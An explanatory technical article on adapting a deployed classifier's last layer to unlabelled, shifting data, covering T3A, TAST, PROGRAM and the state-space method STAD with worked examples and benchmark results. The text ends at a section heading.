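# Adapting a classifier's last layer to unlabelled data after deployment

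## What is last-layer test-time adaptation, and why use it?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. Its developers fit it to labelled examples and then deploy it, usually without changing it again. The inputs it receives after deployment seldom match those examples for long. Fashions change, companies replace their products, and different people appear in photographs, so accuracy falls. Test-time adaptation methods change the deployed model, or its prediction rule, using only the unlabelled inputs it receives. Last-layer test-time adaptation changes only the network's final layer, which turns the network's internal description of an input into one score per class, and keeps the rest frozen.

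*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) classifies test-time adaptation and older ways of handling changed data by what they require. Fine-tuning needs labels for the new data, domain adaptation needs the original labelled training data alongside the new inputs, and test-time training needs a special training run to prepare the model. Test-time adaptation uses the source model (the model as its developers trained it) and the incoming inputs, so it suits an operator whose supplier has withheld the training data for reasons of privacy, bandwidth or profit. Source-free domain adaptation also does without the training data, but *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) treats it as a separate approach because it works through the entire new dataset before making predictions, while test-time adaptation happens as the model makes them. Test-time adaptation methods also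 differ in what they update. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists normalisation layers, prompts, small add-on modules, the inputs themselves and all of the parameters at once.

### Scores and templates

A neural-network classifier splits into two parts. The feature extractor, which is every layer except the last, converts an input x into a vector h, the representation. The last layer holds one vector of the same length for each class, the class weight vector w_k. The score of class k is the dot product

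w_k · h,

which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(w_k · h) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h).

A dot product equals the length of one vector times the length of the other times the cosine of the angle between them. The length of h is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class scores highest. If the class weight vectors also have roughly equal lengths, the highest-scoring class is the one whose vector points most nearly in the direction of h. This is why w_k works as a template, a typical representation of class k against which the last layer compares each input. *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization* (Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2021) describes w_k this way and notes that a template fitted to the training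 data isn't guaranteed to suit new data.

There is evidence that class weight vectors do act as templates. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) tracked image classifiers late in training. Each class's weight vector became proportional to the class's average representation minus the overall average. The networks also came to behave like a simpler rule that assigns each input to the class with the nearest average, and disagreement with that rule on test examples tended towards zero. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists equal numbers of examples in each class and noise-free labels among the conditions for this result, and many deployed classifiers meet neither. Still, the result justifies a substitution that last-layer methods depend on, which is to replace a class's weight vector with a prototype, a vector that stands for the class's typical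 representation. Weight vectors can also serve as prototypes. *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) takes its initial prototypes from the source model's last layer, so it needs no training data to obtain them.

### A shift in the plane

Suppose each representation has only two entries, so we can draw it as an arrow in a plane, and every arrow has length one. The template for class A points right, at 0°, and the template for class B points up, at 90°. The boundary between the classes is halfway between the templates, at 45°. In the training data, A's arrows are spread evenly between −25° and 25° and B's between 65° and 115°, so the classifier makes no mistakes on them.

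Now suppose the inputs change so that every arrow turns by 30°. Class A then occupies the range from 5° to 55°, and class B the range from 95° to 145°, but the templates and the boundary have not moved. The fifth of class A that lies beyond 45° is therefore misclassified as B. An example at 50° scores 0.64 for A and 0.77 for B. If the operator turns both templates by the same 30°, the boundary moves to 75°, the same example scores 0.94 for A and 0.34 for B, and all the errors disappear. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in damaged images, where the corruption shifts the representations while the decision regions of the frozen classifier do not move.

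In practice, the operator doesn't know that the angle is 30°. The method has to infer it from unlabelled arrows, and the model's own predictions are wrong for a fifth of class A. A real shift also may not be a simple rotation. If the shift had moved the two fans on top of each other, no pair of templates could have separated them.

### What arrives after deployment

Xiao and Snoek define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the correct label for any given input stays the same, so p(y|x) does not change. In label shift, the frequency of each class, p(y), changes, but the members of each class look as they did before, so p(x|y) does not change. In concept shift, the same inputs acquire different correct labels. Because p(x) does not change in concept shift, the unlabelled inputs contain no evidence of it, and no method that adapts using only those inputs can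 respond to it. Xiao and Snoek find that the large majority of test-time adaptation methods address covariate shift. Real data often combine covariate and label shift.

The inputs arrive as a stream, and a method processes them in batches. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2024), in *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models*, tried batch sizes from 1 to 2,048. Small batches matter because in practice inputs often arrive one at a time, as Hwang and colleagues point out, and users generally want a correct answer at once, not after a thousand more inputs have arrived.

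The order of examples matters too. A stream can be balanced across classes overall and still contain long runs of a single class, as when a wildlife camera films one herd for an hour. This counts as label shift within a stretch of the stream. The extreme case is a class-sorted stream, in which all the examples of each class arrive together. Researchers use it as a stress test.

Two substitutes stand in for the missing labels. A pseudo-label is the model's own prediction, treated as if it were the true label. Prediction entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads over the classes:

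H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k.

With two classes and natural logarithms, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 99–1 prediction has an entropy of 0.06. On corrupted copies of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often and that heavier corruption raised entropy. Iwasawa and Matsuo found that entropy also rose when they moved classifiers to unfamiliar kinds of image in four other benchmarks. A method can therefore use entropy to filter out unreliable pseudo-labels. However, predictions with lower entropy are more accurate only on average, so some confident mistakes will get through.

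### Eight decades of yearbook portraits

American high-school yearbook photographs are one example. For *A Century of Portraits*, Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) scanned 949 yearbooks from 1905 to 2013 and cropped out the graduating students' faces. They kept the 37,921 faces that looked straight at the camera, from 115 schools in 26 states. Because yearbook portraits follow a standard format, other changes are easy to see. Girls wore finger waves in the 1930s, pin curls in the 1940s and 1950s, and a "winged" flip with distinctive glasses in the 1960s. Long hair, Afros and bouffants followed in the 1970s, then perms. Smiles broadened over the century, apart from a dip between the 1950s and the 1960s, and women smiled more than men throughout. Men's clothes hardly changed, and most men wore suits.

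The students changed along with the styles. Fewer than 10% of American 18-year-olds graduated from high school in the early 1900s, compared with almost half by the end of the 1960s. Until the middle of the century, schools left out most African Americans, especially in the South. If a classifier does worse on the later portraits, the cause could be changes in who appears in them or in how people wore their hair.

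*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of data that drift over time, turned the portraits into a classification task. It dropped the years before 1930, which had few photographs, and kept 33,431 greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. The classifier must predict the student's gender, a binary label, from each image. Schirmer and colleagues follow this set-up, training the source model on portraits from 1930–1969 and testing it on a stream from 1970–2013. Yao and colleagues found that the shift lowered accuracy from 98.0% on held-out portraits from the training period to 79.5% on later ones.

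Ginosar and colleagues produced the labels with an automatic image classifier and sent the difficult cases to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The labels deserve some caution because they record a classifier's or a stranger's judgement of how a student looked.

### The usual alternative: adapting the feature extractor

Most test-time adaptation methods change layers before the last one, often the batch-normalisation layers that many image networks contain. For each channel, such a layer subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. The mean and standard deviation normally come from the training data. The simplest form of feature-extractor adaptation recomputes them from the current test batch and changes nothing else. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*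 (2020) blends the new values with the old ones, because a handful of inputs gives unreliable estimates. Tent, by Wang and colleagues, also recomputes them, then adjusts the scales and offsets, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, by gradient descent to lower the batch's prediction entropy. The recomputed values depend on which classes are in the batch, which can reduce accuracy. When *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) recomputed them on corrupted photographs from just one of ten classes, accuracy fell below 50%.

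### Why touch only the last layer?

An update to the last layer needs only h, which the network has already computed to make its prediction. It doesn't have to send gradients back through the earlier layers (backpropagation), which would take most of the computation in a large network. Because the update needs only h, it also works when the operator has no access to the earlier layers. Schirmer and colleagues mention a provider whose interface returns only embeddings, another word for representations. A customer of that provider can keep their own last layer and adapt it.

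Last-layer methods also work with many network designs. They need only a last layer, which every classifier of the kind described here has, whereas methods that recompute batch-normalisation layers can't be used on the many recent architectures without them. Iwasawa and Matsuo's method, T3A, replaces each class weight vector with an average of test representations, so they could test it on vision transformers as well as older convolutional networks. They also argue that T3A is more stable because it takes no gradient steps, which sometimes go badly wrong on a small amount of unlabelled data.

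The time saved depends on the method. Schirmer and colleagues compared the running times of several methods with that of the unadapted model, on the small yearbook network and on a larger one that classifies satellite images.

| Method | What it changes | Yearbook portraits | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted source model | nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Recomputed batch statistics | feature extractor | 1.0 | 1.1 |
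| Tent | feature extractor | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| T3A | last layer | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| STAD-vMF | last layer | 2.5 | 30.8 |

The figures are running times per batch, as multiples of the source model's. T3A is much faster than Tent on the larger network. STAD-vMF, Schirmer and colleagues' method, fits a statistical model of how the class weight vectors move, and on the satellite images it took almost five times as long as Tent. Its code was not optimised for speed, which explains some of the gap. Even so, avoiding backpropagation clearly doesn't guarantee that a method is fast, and the fastest method in the table adapts the feature extractor.

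Test-time adaptation also makes a model hard to test thoroughly before deployment, and even harder to show that it makes no unfair decisions, because the model can change at any moment. Iwasawa and Matsuo acknowledge this and think it may be better to update the model offline in sensitive applications.

### How much could a new last layer recover?

Adapting the last layer can work only if the frozen representations keep the information that separates the classes. Iwasawa and Matsuo tested this on VLCS, a benchmark of four photograph collections that share five classes. They trained a network on three of the collections, then fine-tuned different parts of it on labelled images from the fourth and measured its accuracy there, repeating the process with each collection held out in turn. Average accuracy was 72.5% with no fine-tuning, 82.9% after tuning the last layer alone and 84.7% after tuning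 the whole network. Tuning the last layer therefore gave about 85% of the gain from tuning everything. The size of the gain varied across the other three benchmarks, but the pattern was generally the same, and it held for other types of network.

That 82.9% is an upper limit reached using labels, which a deployed model doesn't have. The experiment shows that a good last layer exists for the new data, but not whether unlabelled inputs are enough to find it. On the same benchmark, T3A gained 2.3 points without labels, compared with 10.4 for the last layer trained with labels, although T3A started from a better-tuned source model. *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings* (2023) reviews later studies in which retraining the last layer on new data worked very well, but notes that they used far more labelled examples than most operators will have.

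For some shifts, even the best possible last layer performs poorly. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) proves two results for a simple two-layer network. If the shift rescales the correct outputs for the same inputs, some last layer always removes the error, while changing the first layer may fail. If the shift is an invertible transformation of the inputs, some first layer always removes the error, but in some cases no last layer does. For example, many networks set negative internal values to zero, so a shift that makes all of those values negative leaves the last layer with only zeros as input.

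Noise and blur in photographs are closer to this second kind. Schirmer and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with artificial corruptions of increasing severity. The source model averaged 73.5% accuracy. Recomputing the batch statistics raised this to 85.4%, while the best last-layer method reached 77.0%.

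## How can averages of test examples replace the class weights?

If a class weight vector works as a template, an operator could replace it with an average of the new examples from that class, but the new examples are unlabelled. T3A (test-time template adjuster), the method of Iwasawa and Matsuo, sorts them into classes by the source model's predictions and uses prediction entropy to remove the uncertain ones.

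### The algorithm

T3A keeps a support set S_k for each class k. This is a collection of vectors whose average serves as the class's prototype. At the start, S_k has one entry, the source model's weight vector for the class divided by its own length, w_k / ‖w_k‖. When a batch of inputs arrives, T3A takes four steps:

1. The source classifier gives each input a pseudo-label.
2. T3A divides each representation h by its length and adds the result to the support set of the pseudo-labelled class.
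3. In each support set, it discards the entries with the highest prediction entropy, as computed by the source classifier.
4. It averages the remaining entries, c_k = (1/|S_k|) Σ z, and assigns each input in the batch to the class with the highest dot product c_k · h.

The support sets then carry over to the next batch.

Step 1 always uses the source classifier rather than the adjusted one, so a bad prototype can't affect the pseudo-labels of later inputs. T3A therefore avoids the feedback loop in which a model trains on its own worsening mistakes, but its pseudo-labels never improve, however good the prototypes become. T3A also adds each input to a support set before making the final prediction for that input, so a wrong pseudo-label makes the same wrong prediction more likely.

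### One update, with numbers

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the templates for classes A and B point to 0° and 90°, and the data have turned by 30°. An input of class A is now at 30°, so h = (0.87, 0.50). The source classifier scores it 0.87 for A and 0.50 for B, so T3A adds it to A's support set, which now contains (1, 0) and (0.87, 0.50). Their average, A's new prototype, is (0.93, 0.25), which points to 15°. B's prototype is still (0, 1).

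With these prototypes, the arrow at 50° that the source model got wrong would score 0.79 for A and 0.77 for B, so T3A would correctly label it A. But when that arrow arrives, the source classifier labels it B, and T3A adds it to B's support set before making its own prediction. B's prototype becomes (0.32, 0.88), the arrow's score for B rises to 0.88, and T3A wrongly labels it B.

This problem fades as the support sets fill up, because each entry then has less influence on the average. Suppose the two classes arrive in equal numbers for a long time and T3A keeps every entry. A's prototype ends up at about 25° and B's at about 110°, which puts the boundary at about 71°. All of A lies below 55° and all of B above 95°, so the errors disappear. Averaging can therefore work even with a fair number of wrong pseudo-labels, since a sixth of the entries in B's support set really belong to A.

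### Which entries does the filter keep?

The sensible reading of T3A's filter is that it keeps the M entries with the lowest entropy in each class. Iwasawa and Matsuo write that an entry stays if its entropy is no higher than the "M-th largest" in its support set. Taken literally, this would remove only the M − 1 most uncertain entries, so a larger M would discard more. They can't have intended that, because they also describe M as the number of entries to retain, and they tried values from 1 to 100 as well as no filter at all. *Test-Time Adaptation via Self-Training with Nearest Neighbor Information* (Jang, Chung and Chung, 2022), which reused T3A's released code, defines M as the number of support examples per class. The original weight vector is an ordinary entry, so the filter can remove it too.

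In the plane, the arrows far from the old boundary have the lowest entropy. The wrong pseudo-labels lie just past that boundary, so the filter removes them early. But the class A entries with the lowest entropy are near 5°, at the edge of the class's new range, whose centre is 30°. A strict filter therefore gives prototypes that include fewer mislabelled examples but are less typical of the new data.

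Jang and colleagues varied M on the corrupted photographs of CIFAR-10-C, at the highest severity. On pixelated images, the unadapted model's error rate was 47.9%. T3A lowered it to 42.9% with M = 1, 37.5% with M = 100, and 41.2% with no filter, so moderate filtering helped, but the strictest filter did worse than none. On brightened images, the unadapted model's error rate was only 7.0%, and every value of M raised it by 0.3 to 1.3 points, probably because replacing the weights of a nearly correct model with averages based on its own guesses adds noise.

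The filter ignores when an entry was added. A confident entry from the first batch stays until M more confident ones have arrived, so on the yearbook data a portrait from 1970 could still affect a prototype in 2013. STAD, the subject of the next section, takes time into account.

### Should the averages have length one?

T3A's published formula does not rescale the averages. The more unit vectors differ in direction, the shorter their average is, so a class with a scattered support set receives lower scores. Jang and colleagues compare inputs with prototypes by cosine similarity, which ignores length and gives the same predictions as rescaling every average to length one.

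Rescaling the averages can change the outcome. Suppose the data in the plane turn by 60° instead of 30°, so that the source model misclassifies four-fifths of class A. All of those examples go into B's support set. After a long stream with no filter, B's average has a length of 0.72, while A's is almost exactly one. Without rescaling, the boundary moves to about 89° and every error disappears, but with rescaling it stops at about 77° and T3A still misclassifies 17% of class A.

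In this example, a short average was a sign of contamination, so lowering that class's scores was right. But a class with varied members would also have a short average, and lowering its scores would wrongly move some of its inputs to neighbouring classes. Anyone who runs the official code, matsuolab's *Domainbed_contrib*, or rewrites T3A from the formulas should check whether the averages are rescaled, and compare results with and without rescaling.

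### What the old weights contained

T3A discards the length of w_k when it divides by it. Its prototypes also have no counterpart to the bias, a constant that many last layers add to each class's score. Weight lengths and biases can make the source model favour some classes over others, for instance because those classes were more common in the training data. If A's weight vector in the plane had length 1.2 and B's had length 1, the source model's boundary would be at 50°, but T3A would put it at 45° before any test example had influenced the prototypes.

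Iwasawa and Matsuo connect the templates to Bayes' rule,

P(Y|Z) = P(Z|Y) P(Y) / P(Z),

where Z is the representation and Y the class. The templates summarise P(Z|Y), what each class looks like. T3A adjusts that term but has no separate estimate of P(Y), how common each class is. If the class frequencies have changed since training, the loss of the old ones may be an advantage. If they haven't, T3A has discarded something useful. It has not discarded it entirely, because the pseudo-labels still come from the source classifier with its original lengths and biases. The change of scale also alters the probabilities that the model reports, and T3A can harm calibration, as a later section explains.

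### How much did T3A gain?

Iwasawa and Matsuo tested T3A on VLCS and three other benchmarks, each made of four domains (sources or styles of image). They held out each domain in turn, as in their fine-tuning experiment, this time using a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. They chose M using images set aside from the training domains, as an operator would have to do before deployment.

| Benchmark | Contents | Source model | T3A |
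|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | photographs from four collections, 5 classes | 77.7 | 80.0 |
| PACS | art, cartoons, photographs and sketches, 7 classes | 83.6 | 85.3 |
| OfficeHome | household and office objects as art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs, 65 classes | 66.4 | 68.3 |
| TerraIncognita | wild animals from cameras at four locations, 10 classes | 46.5 | 47.0 |
| Average | | 68.6 | 70.1 |

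T3A raised accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points. In domains where the drawing style changes, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 77.1% on sketches, from 77.9% to 80.3% on cartoons and from 53.9% to 56.0% on clip art. The clip-art gain is the most reliable of these, because the standard errors for sketches and cartoons were mostly between one and two points. On PACS photographs, where the source model already reached 97.1%, T3A added only 0.4 points. The average gain on TerraIncognita was small, but results varied by camera location, with accuracy rising 3.4 points at one and falling 1.8 at another.

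A natural alternative is to keep the last layer and train it during deployment. Iwasawa and Matsuo tried this with gradient descent, using Tent's objective of lowering prediction entropy, and average accuracy fell from 68.6% to 67.6%. T3A, by contrast, raised the average on all ten network designs they tried, by 0.6 to 2.2 points.

These tests used networks without active batch-normalisation layers, because the benchmark's standard code leaves them out. When Iwasawa and Matsuo put the layers back, T3A's average gain fell to 0.6 points on ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family, and 0.7 on ResNet-50. On TerraIncognita, T3A lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 39.5% with ResNet-18 and from 45.8% to 44.6% with ResNet-50. Training the last layer by gradient descent on confident pseudo-labels raised accuracy there to 43.1% and 47.0%.

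The comparison with Tent also depends on how the operator chooses the settings. T3A beat the original version of Tent on ResNet-50, 68.5% to 68.0%, when settings were chosen on the training domains, but Tent performed about as well as T3A when they were chosen using labelled images from the test domain. So part of T3A's advantage is that it has only one setting and is hard to tune badly, which matters a lot to an operator without labels.

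### TAST: asking the neighbours

Iwasawa and Matsuo suspected that an average might be too crude a summary of a class, and suggested keeping the reliable examples individually. Jang and colleagues' method, TAST, is a partial step in this direction. They argue that T3A's gains are marginal because it only rearranges its support sets and trains nothing. They add that pseudo-labels taken directly from the source classifier become unreliable under a large shift, when adaptation is most needed.

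TAST builds and filters the support sets as T3A does. It then places 20 small networks, called adaptation modules, on top of the frozen feature extractor. The modules start from random values and share most of their parameters. Each one converts a representation into a vector a quarter of the original length.

For an input x, TAST finds the nearest entries in the support sets, between one and eight of them depending on the setting. Each module computes its own class prototypes by averaging its outputs over each support set, and classifies the neighbours by their closeness to these prototypes. The neighbours' classes become votes:

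p̂(k|x) = (number of neighbours assigned to class k) / (number of neighbours).

If three of four neighbours fall in class A and one in B, the new pseudo-label is 75% A and 25% B. TAST trains each module for one or three gradient steps to move its prediction for x towards this pseudo-label. It then averages the neighbours' class probabilities over all the modules to get the final prediction. This should work because an input and its neighbours usually belong to the same class, even when the shift has moved them all across the old boundary.

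Averaged over the four benchmarks, TAST beat T3A by 1.0 point on ResNet-18 and 0.7 on ResNet-50. On source models trained with three other methods, the lead shrank to between 0.1 and 0.4 points. On ResNet-18, Jang and colleagues also tested neighbours without any modules, which scored 65.8%, compared with 65.4% for T3A. Adding one module lowered this to 65.3%, while 20 modules raised it to 66.4%. The benefit of the randomly initialised modules evidently comes from averaging many of them.

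The results on stylised images show how well a classifier can adapt when its feature extractor stays frozen. Jang and colleagues also built TAST-BN, which uses similar neighbour votes to train the batch-normalisation layers instead of added modules.

| ResNet-18 accuracy (%) | Source model | T3A | TAST | TAST-BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 69.1 | 71.4 | 72.5 | 80.9 |
| Cartoons | 75.1 | 77.1 | 78.3 | 83.7 |
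| Clip art | 47.8 | 49.6 | 50.0 | 51.4 |

On sketches and cartoons, TAST-BN's lead over TAST is much larger than TAST's lead over T3A, so which layers were changed mattered more in these domains than whether the method used averages or neighbours. With the larger network, T3A left accuracy on sketches unchanged at 75.4%, which is another reason for caution about it. On TerraIncognita, however, TAST scored 42.6%, ahead of T3A's 40.2% and TAST-BN's 39.4%.

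Both T3A and TAST need enough examples of every class. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, TAST had an error rate of 60.7%, slightly worse than the unadapted model's 60.4%, while T3A's was 58.3%. Jang and colleagues describe a more severe case on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs in 1,000 classes. Under heavy noise, the source model assigned most images to a subset of the classes, and it took 768 of the 782 batches for every prototype to be updated at least once. T3A has the same weakness, because a class that the source model never predicts keeps its old weight vector.

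### PROGRAM: a graph of prototypes and inputs

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *PROGRAM* that both kinds of pseudo-label leave out useful information. Labels based only on prototypes, as in T3A, reflect each class as a whole but ignore how the test inputs lie around a particular example. Using only neighbours ignores the class as a whole, and near a boundary many neighbours belong to the wrong class. To combine the two, PROGRAM links prototypes and test inputs in a graph and spreads labels along the links.

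For each batch, PROGRAM starts again from the source model's normalised weight vectors. It compares every input with these prototypes and turns the dot products into a soft label, such as 80% A and 20% B. A table Z lists the labels, with one row for each prototype (100% its own class) and one for each input. The strengths of the links are

W = Z D⁻¹ Zᵀ,

where D is a diagonal matrix of the column totals of Z. Two inputs have a strong link if they lean towards the same prototypes. PROGRAM then looks for new labels that agree across strong links without straying too far from the old ones. The solution is

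Y = (1 − λ)(I − λW)⁻¹ Z,

where I is the identity matrix and λ, which Sun and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how far labels spread.

Suppose a batch has four inputs with soft labels of 80% A and 20% B, and a fifth with 45% A and 55% B. After spreading, the fifth has 53% A and 47% B, so its predicted class changes from B to A. The formula pulls uncertain inputs towards the classes that dominate the batch. This helps when most of the batch actually belongs to A, and does harm when the source model has assigned too many inputs to A.

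The graph uses less local information than its description suggests. Rearranging the formula gives Y = ZM, with

M = (1 − λ)(I − λD⁻¹ZᵀZ)⁻¹,

a matrix that has one row and one column per class and is the same for every input in the batch. Two inputs with identical soft labels therefore always receive identical new labels, even if they have quite different neighbours. Every link passes through the prototypes, so what the graph adds is mainly information about the batch as a whole.

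PROGRAM then trains the entire network on the new labels. It treats a label as certain when the classifier and the graph agree on the input's class, and otherwise uses a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. PROGRAM is therefore no longer a last-layer method, and its main results don't isolate the effect of better prototypes.

| Method (ResNet-18) | What it trains | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average | Seconds on PACS |
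|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | nothing | 74.9 | 79.3 | 62.1 | 40.6 | 64.2 | – |
| T3A | nothing | 77.3 | 80.8 | 63.2 | 40.2 | 65.4 | 0.6 |
| TAST | added modules | 77.3 | 81.9 | 63.7 | 42.6 | 66.4 | 6.9 |
| PROGRAM | whole network | 77.8 | 88.0 | 64.6 | 43.2 | 68.4 | 17.9 |

PROGRAM's average is 3.0 points above T3A's, with most of the difference coming from PACS, but PROGRAM takes about 30 times as long. Sun and colleagues also replaced T3A's pseudo-labels with the graph's, which is a fairer test of the graph. On ResNet-50, this raised T3A's average from 68.8% to 69.8%, while the full PROGRAM reached 71.5%. Better pseudo-labels therefore account for a little over a third of PROGRAM's lead on that network.

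The graph accounts for a far smaller share of PROGRAM's improvement over T3A on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10-C, the graph cut T3A's error rate from 26.7% to 25.2%, while the full PROGRAM method cut it to 11.9%.

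## How can the weights follow a population that changes over time?

Because T3A ignores when an example arrived, its prototypes fall behind on a stream that drifts for decades. Averaging only recent examples would reduce the lag but make the averages noisier, because each class would have fewer examples. STAD (state-space test-time adaptation), by Schirmer and colleagues, handles this trade-off with a statistical model of how the class weight vectors change over time. It combines the previous estimate of the vectors with the current batch. The balance between the two depends on how fast the vectors are likely to change and how much the members of a class vary.

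### Class weights as hidden states

A state-space model uses noisy observations to estimate a hidden quantity called the state. For example, a ship tracked by radar moves between readings, and each reading is slightly off, so the navigator combines the ship's expected position with the latest reading. In STAD, the states are the class weight vectors and the observations are the unlabelled representations.

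The transition model describes how the weights move from one step to the next:

p(W_t | W_{t−1}) = Π_k p(w_{t,k} | w_{t−1,k}).

Here w_{t,k} is the weight vector of class k at step t, and W_t is the set of all these vectors. Each vector depends only on its own previous value plus some random movement, so the classes drift independently. If a new camera rotated every class's representations by 30° and a batch contained only class A, STAD would move A's weight vector but not B's, even though the change in A is good evidence of a change in B.

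The second part, the emission model, describes how the weights give rise to representations:

p(h) = Σ_k π_{t,k} p(h | w_{t,k}).

This is a mixture model. Each class forms a cluster around its weight vector, and π_{t,k} is the share of class k in the current batch. STAD estimates the shares separately for each batch, so the classes don't have to be balanced.

The transition model takes one step per batch, however much time has passed. In the main yearbook test, Schirmer and colleagues put all the portraits from one year into a single batch. For the class-sorted stream they used batches of 64, so the same transition model let the weights move much more per year. Changing the batch size therefore changes how fast the weights can drift. Schirmer and colleagues suggest that future work use timestamps.

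### Assigning examples and moving weights

To find a class's weight, STAD needs to know which examples belong to the class, but to assign the examples it needs the weights. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm gets round this by alternating between the two. For each batch, STAD takes these steps:

1. It starts from the latest weights, which for the first batch are the source model's.
2. It gives each example a responsibility for every class, λ_{n,k}, which is the probability that example n belongs to class k. An example might be 80% A and 20% B.
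3. It moves each weight vector to a compromise between its previous position and the examples, counting each example in proportion to its responsibility.
4. It sets each class's share to the average responsibility for that class, and can re-estimate the noise settings too.
5. It classifies the batch with the new weights.

Unlike T3A's pseudo-labels, STAD's responsibilities come from the moving weights. They improve if the weights move in the right direction, but an error in the weights can also make the responsibilities worse, which can then push the weights further off.

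STAD refits a sliding window of recent batches, by default the current one and the three before it. Later batches in the window can correct the estimates for earlier ones, which is called smoothing. Predictions already made don't change, but the corrected weights give the current batch a better starting point. On the yearbook portraits, raising the window setting from 3 to 7 improved accuracy by less than 0.01 points, while running time grows in proportion to the window's length.

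STAD updates the weights on each batch before classifying that same batch. Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026) defend this practice in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*. They argue that, under covariate shift, the new inputs carry information about the current weights, and that using this information leaks no labels because the method has no access to them. They also warn that adapting this way can become unstable, so their argument doesn't guarantee that it helps.

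### The Gaussian version: a Kalman filter for each class

The simplest version of STAD uses Gaussian distributions for both parts of the model. Each class then has its own Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a changing state from observations with Gaussian noise, and the responsibilities link the filters.

A single entry of one weight vector is enough to show how the filter works. Suppose its estimated value is 1.0, with a variance of 0.10. The filter first allows for drift by adding the transition variance, for which STAD's initial value is 0.01, so the uncertainty rises to 0.11. An example that certainly belongs to the class then arrives with a value of 0.6. STAD's initial variance for examples within a class is 0.5, so the filter moves the estimate by

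0.11 / (0.11 + 0.50) = 18%

of the distance to the new value, which brings it to 0.93. Ten examples averaging 0.6 would have a noise variance of only 0.05. The filter would move 69% of the way, to 0.725, and would be more certain of the result.

With full vectors, the variances become D × D matrices, where D is the length of a representation. The filter has to invert matrices of this size, which takes time proportional to D³, and the number of parameters grows as K × D² for K classes. The yearbook network has two classes and 32-entry representations, so K × D² is only 2,048. The network for the satellite images, which come from the FMoW-Time benchmark, has 62 land-use classes and 1,024-entry representations. K × D² is then about 65 million, compared with about 63,000 weights in the last layer itself, and each inversion takes roughly 33,000 times as long as on the yearbook network. Estimating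 that many parameters from a few small batches also makes overfitting more likely. Schirmer and colleagues ran the Gaussian version only on the yearbook portraits.

### The von Mises–Fisher version

The second version, STAD-vMF, scales every representation to length one, keeping only its direction. This reduces computation. Schirmer and colleagues also argue that direction is more reliable after a shift, because a representation's length can reflect features of the training data, such as how common each class was.

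Vectors of length one lie on the surface of a sphere, and the von Mises–Fisher (vMF) distribution is roughly the equivalent of a Gaussian there:

vMF(h; μ, κ) = C_D(κ) exp(κ μ · h).

The vector μ is the central direction, the concentration κ controls how tightly the distribution gathers around it, and C_D(κ) makes the total probability equal one. The spread is the same in every direction around μ, so STAD-vMF, unlike the Gaussian version, can't represent a long, thin cluster. Banerjee, Dhillon and colleagues (2005), in *Clustering on the Unit Hypersphere using von Mises-Fisher Distributions*, derived EM algorithms for mixtures of these distributions and argued that Gaussian mixtures describe data on the hypersphere poorly. Gopal and Yang (2014), in *Von Mises-Fisher Clustering Models*, added a version whose clusters evolve over time. STAD uses their approximate inference method and starts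 each cluster from a class weight vector, which determines the class that the cluster represents.

STAD-vMF has two concentrations. A high κ_trans means that weights move little between steps, and a high κ_ems means that the members of a class lie close to its weight. The update follows from collecting every term in the model's log-probability that contains w_t, the weight of one class at step t:

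κ_trans w_{t−1} · w_t + κ_ems Σ_n λ_n h_n · w_t + κ_trans w_{t+1} · w_t.

Every term is a dot product with w_t, so the sum equals β · w_t, where

β = κ_trans w_{t−1} + κ_ems Σ_n λ_n h_n + κ_trans w_{t+1}.

The exponential of β · w_t has the form of another vMF distribution, with central direction β/‖β‖ and concentration γ = ‖β‖. The new weight therefore points along a sum of the old weight and the examples. If the examples and the old weight point in similar directions, β is long and the estimate is more certain. The last term of β comes from smoothing and disappears for the newest batch, which has no later step yet. In the full algorithm, the expected values of the neighbouring weights replace w_{t−1} and w_{t+1}.

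The responsibilities are even simpler. If all the classes have equal shares and the same κ_ems, the constants C_D cancel:

λ_{n,k} = exp(κ_ems w_k · h_n) / Σ_j exp(κ_ems w_j · h_n).

This is the softmax of the ordinary last-layer scores, each first divided by a temperature of 1/κ_ems. A low temperature makes the result more extreme. If the shares or concentrations differ between classes, they act as a bias for each class.

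In the earlier two-dimensional example, the arrow at 50° belongs to class A but scores 0.64 for A and 0.77 for B. At a temperature of 1, its responsibility for B is 53%. With κ_ems = 100, the odds in favour of B exceed 200,000 to 1, so the soft assignment counts the arrow almost entirely as B, the wrong class.

Schirmer and colleagues' formula for the final predictions omits κ_ems. The predicted class is the same with or without it, but the confidence could be 53% in one case and almost 100% in the other. Anyone who uses the probabilities should check whether the code includes κ_ems.

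### How far does one example turn a weight?

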